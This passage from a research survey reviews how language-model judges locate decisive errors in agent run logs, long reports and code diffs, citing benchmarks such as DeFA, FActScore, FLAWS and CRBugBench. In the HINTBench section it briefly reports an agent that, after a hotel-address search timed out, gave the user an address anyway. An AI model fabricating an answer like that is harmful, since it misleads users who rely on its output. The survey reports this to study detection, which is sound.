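Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three procedures on all 184 runs with three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They also tested a method of their own, called DeFA. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Procedure | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 15–18% | 46–47% |
| Step by step | 22–27% | 41–42% |
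| Binary search | 32–38% | 45–50% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 55–57% |

Judging step by step still identifies the exact step more often than reading the whole log does, but it does worse with all three models if an answer one step away also counts. The judge that reads the whole log evidently names a step next to the right one quite often. It may miscount in a long log, or blame an instruction when the annotators blamed the agent that carried it out. The difference hardly matters to a developer who will read that part of the log anyway, but an automatic system that restarts the run from the named step needs the exact one.

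Binary search is now better than step-by-step judgement at finding the exact decisive step. It needs only about seven decisions for a run of 100 steps, and a false alarm at an early step doesn't end the search. Choosing the wrong half makes it miss the decisive step, but newer models seem to choose the right half more reliably than GPT-4o did.

Details of the prompt may matter more than the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the exact step in 15 percent of runs when Deng and colleagues gave it the whole log. In *TRAJDEBUG*, the same model also read whole logs of the same 184 runs but named the exact step in about 35 percent. This 20-point difference is larger than the gap between reading all at once and reading step by step in either year. The most likely causes are how the log was presented and how the question was worded. A study that tests only one prompt per procedure can't show that one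 procedure is better in general.

DeFA is designed to examine each step closely without losing the connections between steps. It divides a long log into segments and gives the model one segment in full, along with summaries of all the others, including later ones. The model identifies which steps used the results of earlier steps and lists those that might have broken a requirement of the task. It then traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. Finally, it compares the suspected errors and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The method takes about nine model calls per run.

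In one Who&When run, the task was to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the system answered five at step 19. The right answer was six. The mistake is visible at step 19, but that step only repeats an earlier result. DeFA traced the number back to step 16, where the agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, although it was in the table.

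Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the connections between steps matter a great deal. With GLM-5.2, the labelled step was among the final suspects in 83 percent of runs, and DeFA chose it in 53 percent. When Deng and colleagues kept the same suspects and evidence but removed the information on how errors had spread, accuracy fell to 40 percent. Finding steps that look wrong is therefore only part of the job, and often the easier part. A judge must also choose the decisive step among them, which it has no good way to do if it scores each step in isolation.

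Long runs remain hard to judge. DeFA's accuracy with GLM-5.2 was 46 percent on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17 percent on runs of 33 to 130 steps, which was still better than any of the seven other methods in the comparison. The 17 percent figure is probably based on about 29 runs. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, *TRAJDEBUG* reports 24 percent accuracy for its own method and 7 to 17 percent for seven models that read the whole log at once. Some of these errors may be due to the labels, since annotators often disagree about which step was decisive.

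Judges again do better when the errors are planted. Deng and colleagues also tested the methods on 300 runs from the successor to Who&When, in which researchers had planted the errors. DeFA found the exact step in 76 to 80 percent of them, compared with 68 to 72 percent for reading the run all at once and 66 to 72 percent for reading it step by step. Going step by step had almost no advantage over reading all at once, perhaps partly because many of these runs are short. Planted errors also tend to stand out, so almost any procedure can find them.

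### Noticing trouble without finding its source

The scores on failed runs don't measure how well judges do when they aren't told whether a run contains an error. Fan and colleagues had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and asked 20 models to do the same. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the human label on 81.6 percent of steps. It correctly identified the first wrong step in only 65.8 percent of runs, even counting error-free runs in which it correctly flagged nothing.

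The rule for dependent errors helps explain the gap. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a 12-step run and builds on it until the end, so that steps 4 to 12 all count as wrong. A judge that first flags an error at step 7 labels nine of the 12 steps correctly, or 75 percent, but misses the step where the error began. If it could stop the agent, it would do so three steps late. The two models whose mistakes the researchers examined in detail labeled steps correct too often, which makes this kind of delay more likely.

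*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in runs where nobody attacks the agent but its own mistakes can cause serious harm. In one example, a search for a hotel's address times out, and the agent gives the user an address anyway. The 596 runs average 24 steps, and a risky run can contain several risky steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at deciding whether a run was risky. When it also had to find the risky steps and assign each to one of five categories, its score fell to 46. With 12 narrower types instead, it scored 36, and no model reached 37.

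Those low scores measure more than localization. The last ten points were lost only because the list of types grew, and a judge that finds the exact step but names the wrong type gets no credit. But a step within three of the right one counts as correct. In a 24-step run, that can make seven steps acceptable for a single error, so a random guess would be close enough up to 29 percent of the time. A score that ignored the type and required the exact step would be more useful to someone who wants to know where to look.

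The opposite pattern also occurs. Mohammadi's smaller judge flagged nearly every run but usually identified the planted step. A developer can therefore use one judge to choose which runs to examine and another to search them.

Step verdicts can be useful even when they don't identify the source of an error. Fan and colleagues used them to choose among eight attempts at the same research task. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning took the first attempt it judged successful as a whole, the chosen attempt was right in 56.6 percent of tasks. When it used its step labels to choose among the attempts it had judged successful, the figure rose to 64.2 percent. Choosing only by the share of correct steps gave 54.7 percent, slightly worse than using whole-run verdicts alone. The percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, which would make the improvement four tasks. But for the other four judges, combining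 the two kinds of verdict also either improved on whole-run verdicts alone or matched them.

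## Marking errors in long text by span or claim

A written report has no steps, so a judge that assesses it in parts has to use another unit. It can mark the exact words that are wrong, check each claim, or score each sentence. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* did better when they saw only the edited passage of a report, but a judge given a new report has to find the relevant passage on its own.

### One wrong dose, three procedures

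Suppose a long report on arthritis treatment contains this paragraph:

> Methotrexate reduces inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis. Adults usually start on 7.5 mg once a day. Regular blood tests check the liver and the blood count.

The correct schedule is once a week, and daily doses have killed patients.

A span-level judge copies out the faulty words, such as "once a day", and gives them a severity, such as "major", or a category, such as "contradicts the source". *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write its reason first and then quote the faulty words. Quoting is safer than asking for the words' position in the text, because models often get positions wrong.

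A claim-level judge first rewrites the paragraph as short statements with one piece of information each:

1. Methotrexate reduces inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis.
2. Adults usually start methotrexate at 7.5 mg per dose.
3. Adults take methotrexate once a day.
4. Regular blood tests check the liver.
5. Regular blood tests check the blood count.

It then looks up each statement in a trusted source, such as a drug reference, and finds no support for the third. The rewritten second and third statements have to name the drug, because nobody could check "adults take it once a day" without knowing what "it" is.

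A sentence-level judge gives each of the three sentences a verdict and fails the second. The reader still has to work out whether the amount or the schedule is wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40 percent of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed true and false information. The sentences contained 4.4 facts each on average.

The pipeline in *Enoki* (2026) combines the procedures by checking claims and then tracing each unsupported one back to the words it came from. But omissions leave no text to mark or check, so Kasner and colleagues recommend combining span marking with other methods.

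### Turning marks into a score

Translation researchers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which adds up penalties for errors. In the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), annotators mark up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. A major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets a penalty of 25. A document's score is the average over its segments.

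If the wrong dose is the only error in a report of 100 segments, the average penalty is 0.05. A report with a harmless minor error in every tenth segment gets 0.10, so it looks twice as bad.

Adding up the penalties without dividing by the number of segments would keep the penalty for the wrong dose at 5 points, however long the report is. But Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that the total grows with length. A text with two major errors gets a penalty of 10, and the same text written out twice gets 20, although its quality hasn't changed. Minor errors also add up. The best human translation in Freitag and colleagues' English–German test had 0.54 penalty points per segment for minor errors alone. At that rate, a 100-segment report would have 54 points for minor errors, and the 5 points for a deadly dose would hardly stand out.

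A heavier weight for dangerous errors would help. Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors because it produced stable rankings that still separated the translation systems, a criterion that has little to do with harm. They also dropped the "critical" severity that many versions of MQM include, because its meaning depends on the context. Dropping it makes sense for comparing news translations, but in a medical report it removes the most important category.

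FActScore takes the share of claims that a source supports. For a text $y$,

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y}.$$

A text with 49 true claims and one dangerous falsehood scores 98 percent, while the five-claim paragraph above scores 80 percent with the same falsehood. The falsehood counts for less in the longer text, even though every claim in both texts received the right verdict. Averaging the verdicts therefore dilutes the error even after the output is split into parts, just as mean pooling dilutes a single high suspicion score.

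Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives every fact equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable for their purpose, which was to measure how accurate a model's biographies are on average, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to act on a particular text.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this matters. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then made two altered versions of every answer, one that leaves out the most important fact and one that falsifies it. They also tried a stricter rule, under which GPT-4o labels some claims as vital to the question and the judge flags the answer if any of them lacks support.

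| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, open-ended questions | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| FActScore, single-answer questions | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Answers flagged by the vital-claim rule, open-ended | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |
| Answers flagged by the vital-claim rule, single-answer | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowers FActScore by only 5 or 6 points, about the drop expected from one or two wrong claims in an answer with 22 to 29 claims. Removing the key fact makes almost no difference to the score, and the vital-claim rule flags fewer answers after the removal because there are fewer vital claims that could fail.

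The vital-claim rule catches most of the falsified answers, but it also flags about half of the unaltered ones. Some of those flags are probably correct, because GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own. The rule's paired discrimination is 0.45 on single-answer questions and 0.21 on open-ended ones. It does worse on open-ended questions partly because their answers have about 11 vital claims each, compared with four for single-answer questions, which means more false alarms. The key fact is also less clear when somebody asks for a biography.

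The same choice between an average and a maximum arises within a span. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a detector scores every token, and each named entity gets the highest score among its tokens.

### Marking errors before giving a verdict

Marking errors might also make people read more carefully and reach different verdicts. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in ten sets of news translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. Two or three of the sets in each language pair were by humans. Crowd workers, researchers and translators had already given each segment of these translations an overall score for the official ratings of an annual competition.

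Error marking ranked all the human translations first, while the official ratings had ranked a human translation last in both language pairs.

But most of the change seems to come from using professional translators rather than from marking errors. Freitag and colleagues had another group of professionals give overall ratings from 0 to 6 without marking anything. This group also put all the human translations first and ranked the machine systems in nearly the same order. On individual segments, the two groups' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so marking errors may have made a difference there. It's hard to say how much, because different people did the two tasks and there was no independent record of the right scores.

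Kocmi and colleagues combined the two methods in a protocol called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as minor or major, then score the segment from 0 to 100. To check whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense."

ESA annotators marked the nonsense words in only 56 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for experts using MQM. Yet the ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86 percent of cases, while the experts' MQM penalties were worse for the damaged version in 78 percent. The ESA annotators evidently noticed more than they marked, so a verdict calculated only from their marks would lose some information. When Kocmi and colleagues used ESA to rank translation systems, the annotators' direct scores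 also matched an independent expert ranking better than scores calculated from their marks did. These results are a good reason to ask for an overall verdict as well as the marks.

Later protocols are meant to make marking faster. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), a model marks errors first and people then correct its work. The number of marks per segment rose from 0.5 to 1.6, and the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Annotators agreed with each other more, and they rarely added a mark to a segment where the model had found nothing. The paper concludes that the model has high recall, but the annotators may have stopped looking closely at segments without marks. Planting errors that the model is known to miss would show which explanation is right.

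Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, instead showed professional translators several translations of the same text side by side. With three translations on the screen rather than one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. But the annotators also marked fewer errors (1.5 per segment, down from 1.9) and gave all ten translation systems higher average scores. They may have become more lenient, or they may have overlooked more errors. If they overlooked more, the gains in speed and agreement don't help someone looking for one serious error.

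### Errors planted in scientific papers

*FLAWS* comes closer to testing whether judges can find a decisive fragment in a long text. The researchers took machine-learning papers accepted by a leading conference in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 listed each paper's main claims and altered one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The researchers discarded edits that the same model considered too easy to spot or found when told that the paper contained an error. About a third of Gemini's errors and a twentieth of GPT 5's survived these filters and the conversion to PDF. The final set has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Human annotators checked 118 of the errors and judged 110 valid.

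Five models read the papers and returned up to ten excerpts each, with the most serious suspected error first. A model gets credit if one of its excerpts matches any passage that the planted error affects. For an excerpt $x$ and an affected passage $y$, the similarity is

$$S(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{word edits needed to turn } x \text{ into } y}{\text{number of words in the longer of the two}}.$$

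A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. If one text is longer, the program also compares the shorter text with runs of sentences from the longer one. A language model can approve matches that this calculation misses. Exact boundaries therefore matter little. A limit on excerpt length stops a model from quoting the whole paper. The automatic scoring gave the same result as the human annotators on 246 of the 253 answers where the annotators agreed with each other.

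| Model | Found with its first excerpt | Within three | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These rates are low partly by design, since the filters removed the errors that were easy to find. They don't show how often the models miss errors in ordinary papers, and today's stronger models would probably find more. A model that misses an error once may find it on another attempt. In the final test, Gemini found 23 percent of the errors it had planted, although it had missed all of them during filtering. The final test's more lenient scoring may explain part of this improvement.

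Models that return more excerpts also have an advantage in the last column. GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine, and Gemini four. GPT 5 averaged about 8.5 excerpts per paper, so a reader would have to check about 22 excerpts for every planted error found. Some of the excerpts that don't contain a planted error might point to real mistakes in the original papers. The researchers didn't report how many excerpts the models return for unaltered papers, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

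### Where an error begins and ends

People often disagree about which words to mark. In the methotrexate paragraph, one annotator might mark only "day", another "once a day", and a third the whole sentence. All three have found the error, but the usual measure gives them very different scores. Precision is the share of the judge's marked words that the reference annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the reference annotator's marked words that the judge marked. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the F1 score is

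$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference marks only "day", a judge that marks "once a day" gets an F1 of 0.5, and one that marks the whole nine-word sentence gets 0.2.

Agreement between people can be just as low. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked crowd workers to mark unsupported statements in short advertisements that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The F1 between two groups of workers was 0.34 for hotels with longer descriptions and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. When the groups also had to agree on the type of error, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

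Most of this disagreement is about whether a statement is wrong, not where the error begins and ends, so more generous rules for matching spans can't fix it. Experts rechecked a sample of the marks and found that slightly over half contained no error. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which used the false claim that a hotel in Dubai had a view of the Hudson River. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked facts they couldn't quickly find in the description.

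Professional annotators are inconsistent too. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM experts re-annotate the same translations after two months. They again marked some error in the same segment 62 percent of the time, but their new marks overlapped with the old ones in only 29 percent of cases. People can still reach similar scores when they mark different words. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM raters of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is higher than the agreement on overall ratings.

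If people disagree this much, a model's low agreement with them is weak evidence about its quality. Kasner and colleagues therefore checked individual marks without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5 percent of 216 marks by language models fully correct, compared with 45 percent of 108 marks by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. The sample included equal numbers from common and rare error categories, so these percentages may not hold in normal use. Only about half of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with text that people had marked, which suggests that the models found real errors that people had missed. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

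For oversight, a mark may only need to overlap with the error. A doctor directed to the sentence about the starting dose will see that "day" should be "week", whichever words the judge marked. Exact boundaries matter more if developers use the marks in training to penalize particular words.

The newest results give this reply some support. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines human-annotated datasets covering six tasks, with 6,461 texts in total. GPT-5-mini with reasoning had an average F1 of 0.50 when scored by word and 0.69 when scored by sentence. It marked at least part of 75 percent of the spans that people had marked. GPT-5.4 attributed 64 percent of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely to mistakes in the human labels, but no human checked those explanations.

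Most of these texts are short, averaging 97 words. GPT-5-mini scored lowest, 0.26, on the dataset with the longest answers, which average 278 words. Length may not be the reason, since the model scored 0.53 on two datasets with answers of about 182 words. *Enoki* has answers nearly nine times as long as those in RAGTruth, a widely used dataset also in Huang and Lane's collection. The automatic labels in *Enoki* matched human labels with an F1 of 0.87 by sentence and 0.57 by span, so even in long answers, finding the right sentence is much easier than finding the exact words.

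Huang and Lane also tested detectors trained for the task. The best scored 0.52 overall, slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but much of that score came from data similar to its training set. It scored 0.87 on questions from the dataset it was trained on and 0.44 on another set of questions. A developer choosing a detector for medical reports should therefore test it on such reports.

Overlap alone is too easy a test, because a judge that marks the whole text overlaps with every error. When GPT-5-mini marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones. That is harmless for one marked passage in a report, but not for fifty. A judge that marks too much can also get a high sentence score. In one of Huang and Lane's datasets, 91 percent of the texts contain an error and most texts are about one sentence long, so a judge that flagged every sentence would score about 0.91.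 The best score on that dataset was 0.906, from a detector that flagged nearly everything.

Testing a judge with word-level F1 can also dilute a short but serious error, because each error counts in proportion to its length. Suppose a human annotator marks two errors in a text about a drug, 30 words of exaggerated praise and the single word "day" in the dosing schedule. A judge that marks only the praise has a recall of 30/31, or 97 percent, and an F1 of 0.98, although it missed the error that could kill someone. Counting each error once, whatever its length, would lower recall to 50 percent. Recall for dangerous errors, reported separately, would be zero.

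## Reviewing only what changed

A span-level judge has to search the whole text for errors, even if somebody approved most of it last week. In diff-focused judgement, the judge skips the approved part. If the online shop in the second running example has 300,000 lines of code, a reviewer of the invoice change reads 1,200 of them, or 0.4 percent. The diff also shows the old ownership check as a removed line, so the reviewer can see that this protection is gone.

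Skipping the unchanged parts is safe only if the old version was sound and the change breaks nothing elsewhere. A 1,200-line diff is also still long enough that a reviewer can miss a decisive line, just as in a long report.

Judges can focus on changes by reviewing a code diff, comparing two versions of a text that differ in one place, or comparing a system's state before and after an agent's run. Most of the evidence comes from code review.

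### Bugs that people later fixed

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which is a diff with a short description. Colleagues review it before merging it into the main code. For CRBugBench (October 2026), Yang and colleagues collected pull requests that contained a bug somebody later fixed. They started from 106 popular open-source projects in five programming languages and found bugs in two ways.

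Reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the merge. Yang and colleagues gathered 1.4 million review threads, removed comments that were automated, very short or rejected, and sampled 90 threads per project. A language model then discarded comments about style, naming and similar matters, which left 865 bugs.

To find other bugs that had slipped through, the researchers began with 195,075 merged pull requests that looked like bug fixes and kept those linked to a proper bug report. They then looked up the earlier change that had last touched the lines each fix altered. That change might only have reformatted the lines, so a language model checked whether it had introduced the bug. This left 689 pairs, each made up of a fix and the change that introduced the bug.

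The final benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 projects, 500 of each kind. The AI reviewer gets the diff, the description and the whole project as it stood at the time, but no hint that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments, most serious first. Three language models vote on whether any comment describes the known bug, and their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 40 reviews.

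Claude Opus 4.6, the best reviewer in February 2026, identified the known bug within its first five comments in 47.7 percent of tasks. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 71.9 percent, at about $3 per review. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Labs have released stronger models since then, so the best rate today is probably higher.

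Part of the improvement comes from writing more comments:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the first comment | 36% | 42% |
| Bug in the first three | 47% | 63% |
| Bug in the first five | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The 24-point gain shrinks to 6 points if only the first comment counts. The top-five measure counts up to five comments, but Opus 4.6 rarely wrote that many. CRBugBench measures recall but not false alarms, so its results can't show how many of the extra comments were worth reading.

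### What makes a bug easier to miss

Yang and colleagues then estimated how the chance of catching a bug depends on the size of the diff, holding other recorded features of the change, the bug and the project constant. They express the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the logarithm of the number of changed lines rises by one standard deviation, the odds of detection are multiplied by 0.591. For a bug with a 72 percent chance of detection, this gives

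$$\frac{0.72}{0.28} \approx 2.57, \qquad 2.57 \times 0.591 \approx 1.52, \qquad \frac{1.52}{1 + 1.52} \approx 0.60.$$

The chance falls from 72 to about 60 percent, and a second step of the same size would lower it to 47 percent. Because the scale is logarithmic, each step multiplies the number of lines by the same factor. If that factor were four, the first step would go from the median change of 189 lines to a change of 756 lines.

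Dilution would produce this pattern, but so would subtler bugs, which big changes may contain. Big changes probably also contain more bugs, and a reviewer that reports a different real bug is counted as missing the known one. Changes that touch several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and settings, were also harder to review (odds ratio 0.795 for each additional kind).

The size of the whole project had no significant effect after accounting for the size of the diff. This is what we would expect if reviewing the diff spares the judge from reading the unchanged code.

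The odds of detection were 2.621 times as high for bugs that a reader can recognize from the diff alone as for bugs that require wider knowledge. If a bug that requires wider knowledge has a 50 percent chance of being found, a similar bug that is visible in the diff has a chance of about 72 percent. Line 814 should belong to the easier group, since the diff shows the removed ownership check.

Visibility also helps explain why reviewers did worse on company code. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two very large proprietary code bases, and scores fell by up to 25.5 points. Only 23 percent of these bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46 percent in the open-source tasks. This difference explains only a fifth of the gap. The rest may arise because the models lack specialized knowledge of the company code, or because they saw the open-source code in training.

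Most misses happened after the reviewer had opened the faulty file. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened that file in 95.6 percent of runs and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. In one task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Running the code might have exposed some of these errors, but reviewers did so in only 8 percent of their actions.

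### More effort and a second pair of eyes

The researchers tried several ways to get more out of the same models. In one, they prompted for comprehensive findings instead of only the important ones requested in the standard prompt. In another, they had several agents share the work.

| Model and change | Gain in top-five recall | Cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, comprehensive prompt | +5.8 points | 1.1 times |
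| GPT-5.6 Sol, comprehensive prompt | +5.3 points | 0.9 times |
| Claude Opus 5, comprehensive prompt | −0.8 points | 1.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviews merged into one | +4.7 points | 5.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, helper agents for separate questions | +1.2 points | 3.6 times |

The better prompt costs almost nothing and does as well as five merged reviews. It did not help Opus 5, which already wrote long lists of findings. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, rose from about 36 to 57 percent when it reasoned for longer, but this cost 23 times as much.

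Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. This figure follows almost entirely from how they built the benchmark. People caught the pre-merge half by definition, and Opus 5 caught 64.2 percent of the other half, so the total is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.642 = 0.821$. The 50 percent credited to people isn't a measured detection rate either, because the count omits bugs that nobody has found yet. The more useful finding is that people did better than agents on maintainability problems and worse on severe bugs and reliability problems.

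### A fifteenfold drop that size may not explain

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far steeper effect of size. They had five models review 100 small code samples with one planted bug each and 50 real pull requests from well-known projects. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five:

| Lines in the diff | Samples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
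| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

F1 falls by a factor of 15 from the smallest diffs to the largest, and the paper calls diff size the dominant predictor, but the table can't separate the effect of size from that of using synthetic or real diffs. No synthetic diff was longer than 40 lines, so the first two rows contain all 100 synthetic samples and only two real ones, while the last two rows are entirely real. F1 rises with size among the synthetic samples and falls only slightly among the real ones, so nearly all of the drop comes at the switch from synthetic to real samples.

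Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on the synthetic samples and 0.066 on the real ones, and the other four models' scores dropped even more. Planted bugs tend to be easier to spot, which surely explains part of this gap. But the labels for the real samples are doubtful. Kumar, Bararia and Raj took pull requests that fixed bugs and used a program to mark the lines each fix removed or changed as the bug's location. The models seem to have reviewed the fix itself. If so, a model that correctly found nothing wrong with the repaired code would have scored zero.

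Their external check supports this. On 50 other real pull requests, where people had selected the comments a good review should contain, Haiku's F1 was 0.364. That is still less than half its synthetic score, but more than five times the 0.066. The paper comes from a project that sells code review. The paper's advice to split large diffs into chunks fits the idea of dilution, but the researchers didn't test it.

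### Human reviewers and the order of files

People reviewing a large change also have to spread their attention across its files, which most review tools show in alphabetical order. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests with at least two files from 182 projects. They counted a file as having an escaped bug if a bug-fixing commit modified it in the next pull request that touched it.

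Files shown first had an escaped bug in 56.7 percent of cases, and files in position 30 in 61.5 percent. The rate varied more with the number of files in the pull request: it was over 60 percent for two or three files, 35.1 percent for ten and over 59 percent for more than twenty. Each additional file also reduced the odds that reviewers would comment on a given file by 8.7 percent. A file with a 50 percent chance of a comment would have about a 29 percent chance if the pull request contained ten more files.

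These findings don't show that reviewers miss bugs in a file because it is shown later. Files in "tests" or "utils" folders come late in alphabetical order and may need fixing more often regardless of position. Only a pull request with at least 30 files can have a file in position 30, so the effect of position is mixed with the effect of size. The measure of escaped bugs is also rough. It relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in the notes that developers attach to their changes, and a bug may be much older than the review it is attributed to. An overall rate of 57 percent is hard to believe as a rate of missed bugs. Rahman, Codabux and Roy claim only an association, and for position it is very weak (a correlation of 0.02).

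An earlier controlled experiment with 106 people, which they cite, is better evidence that position matters. Participants were 64 percent more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

The dip at ten files is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. That is plausible, but a two-file change may also be an urgent repair to code that keeps breaking, and that code would soon need another repair no matter who reviewed this one. The dip is therefore not a reason to pad small changes to ten files.

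### The diff alone or the diff with its surroundings

A diff omits whatever the programmer should have changed but didn't. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a companion survey of developers, some reviewers complained about this, and 28.5 percent named dependencies between files as a difficulty. Giving the reviewer more than the diff may help, depending on how the reviewer gets the extra material.

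In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared GPT-5 with only the diff to GPT-5 with access to the whole project and the ability to run code. Human evaluators found that the second version caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The diff-only version also found many important problems, but with a lot of noise. On code with deliberately inserted bugs, annotators had preferred critiques by CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 model for critiquing code, to those written by humans. Trębacz and colleagues now describe CriticGPT as built for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment.

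Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found the opposite. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests with a prompt containing the diff and a summary, then with added information about the surrounding code, then with outlines of the tests as well. All eight scored best with the diff and summary alone, finding 21 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. On issues that depend on surrounding code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when it received information about that code.

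Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but the longest prompt was only about 500 tokens longer than the shortest. A simpler explanation is that the added material took the place of changed code. Prompts were limited to 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, with about 40 percent of the space intended for changed code, and files that didn't fit were left out. The average pull request added 218 lines, which alone could fill such a prompt. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't look up what they needed. The OpenAI reviewer could, which is probably the most important difference between the two tests.

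What the model is asked to do also matters. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) gave the model neighbouring code and similar past changes along with the code under review. This context raised an exact-match score by 3.8 points when the model had to list all the issues it saw, but by only 1.2 points when it had to name the main one.

A reviewer can also read the trajectory, the record of how an agent produced the code. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had coding agents complete 113 tasks and compared reviewers that saw the diff and the project with reviewers that also saw the trajectory. Adding the trajectory raised average recall from 23.0 to 25.9 percent, although recall fell slightly for code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the trajectory text. When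 they first had to turn the trajectory into a short list of questions linked to evidence, recall reached 30.4 percent. On the 51 issues that explained why a solution had failed its tests, recall rose from 22.9 to 40.4 percent.

One agent, for example, added a new conversion function to a Python library and remarked that developers' custom conversion rules would still apply. The diff did not show this assumption, but a reviewer that read the remark tested it and found that the new function ignored those rules.

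However, these gains may come simply from the user's request, which is at the start of the trajectory and which the diff-only reviewers never saw. A reviewer that is told what the code is supposed to do has an advantage even if it reads nothing else. Giving every reviewer the request would show how much the rest of the trajectory adds. In all six combinations of coding model and review tool, the diff-only reviewers also found some issues that the reviewers with the question list had missed, so extra material can also distract reviewers.

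### Which comments are worth making

A reviewer with perfect access still has to decide which suspicions to report. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm, through lost trust, as losing another five minutes. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 15 percent chance of being right. If catching the bug saves 100 hours, as it might with line 814, a 0.2 percent chance is enough. A reviewer that requires the same confidence for every comment will therefore either send developers too many trivial comments or fail to mention unlikely disasters.

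OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because developers ignore noisy tools. By October 2025 its reviewer was handling over 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and within OpenAI authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. That suggests the comments are useful, but the figure doesn't cover possible problems the reviewer left unreported.

### Splitting a large change

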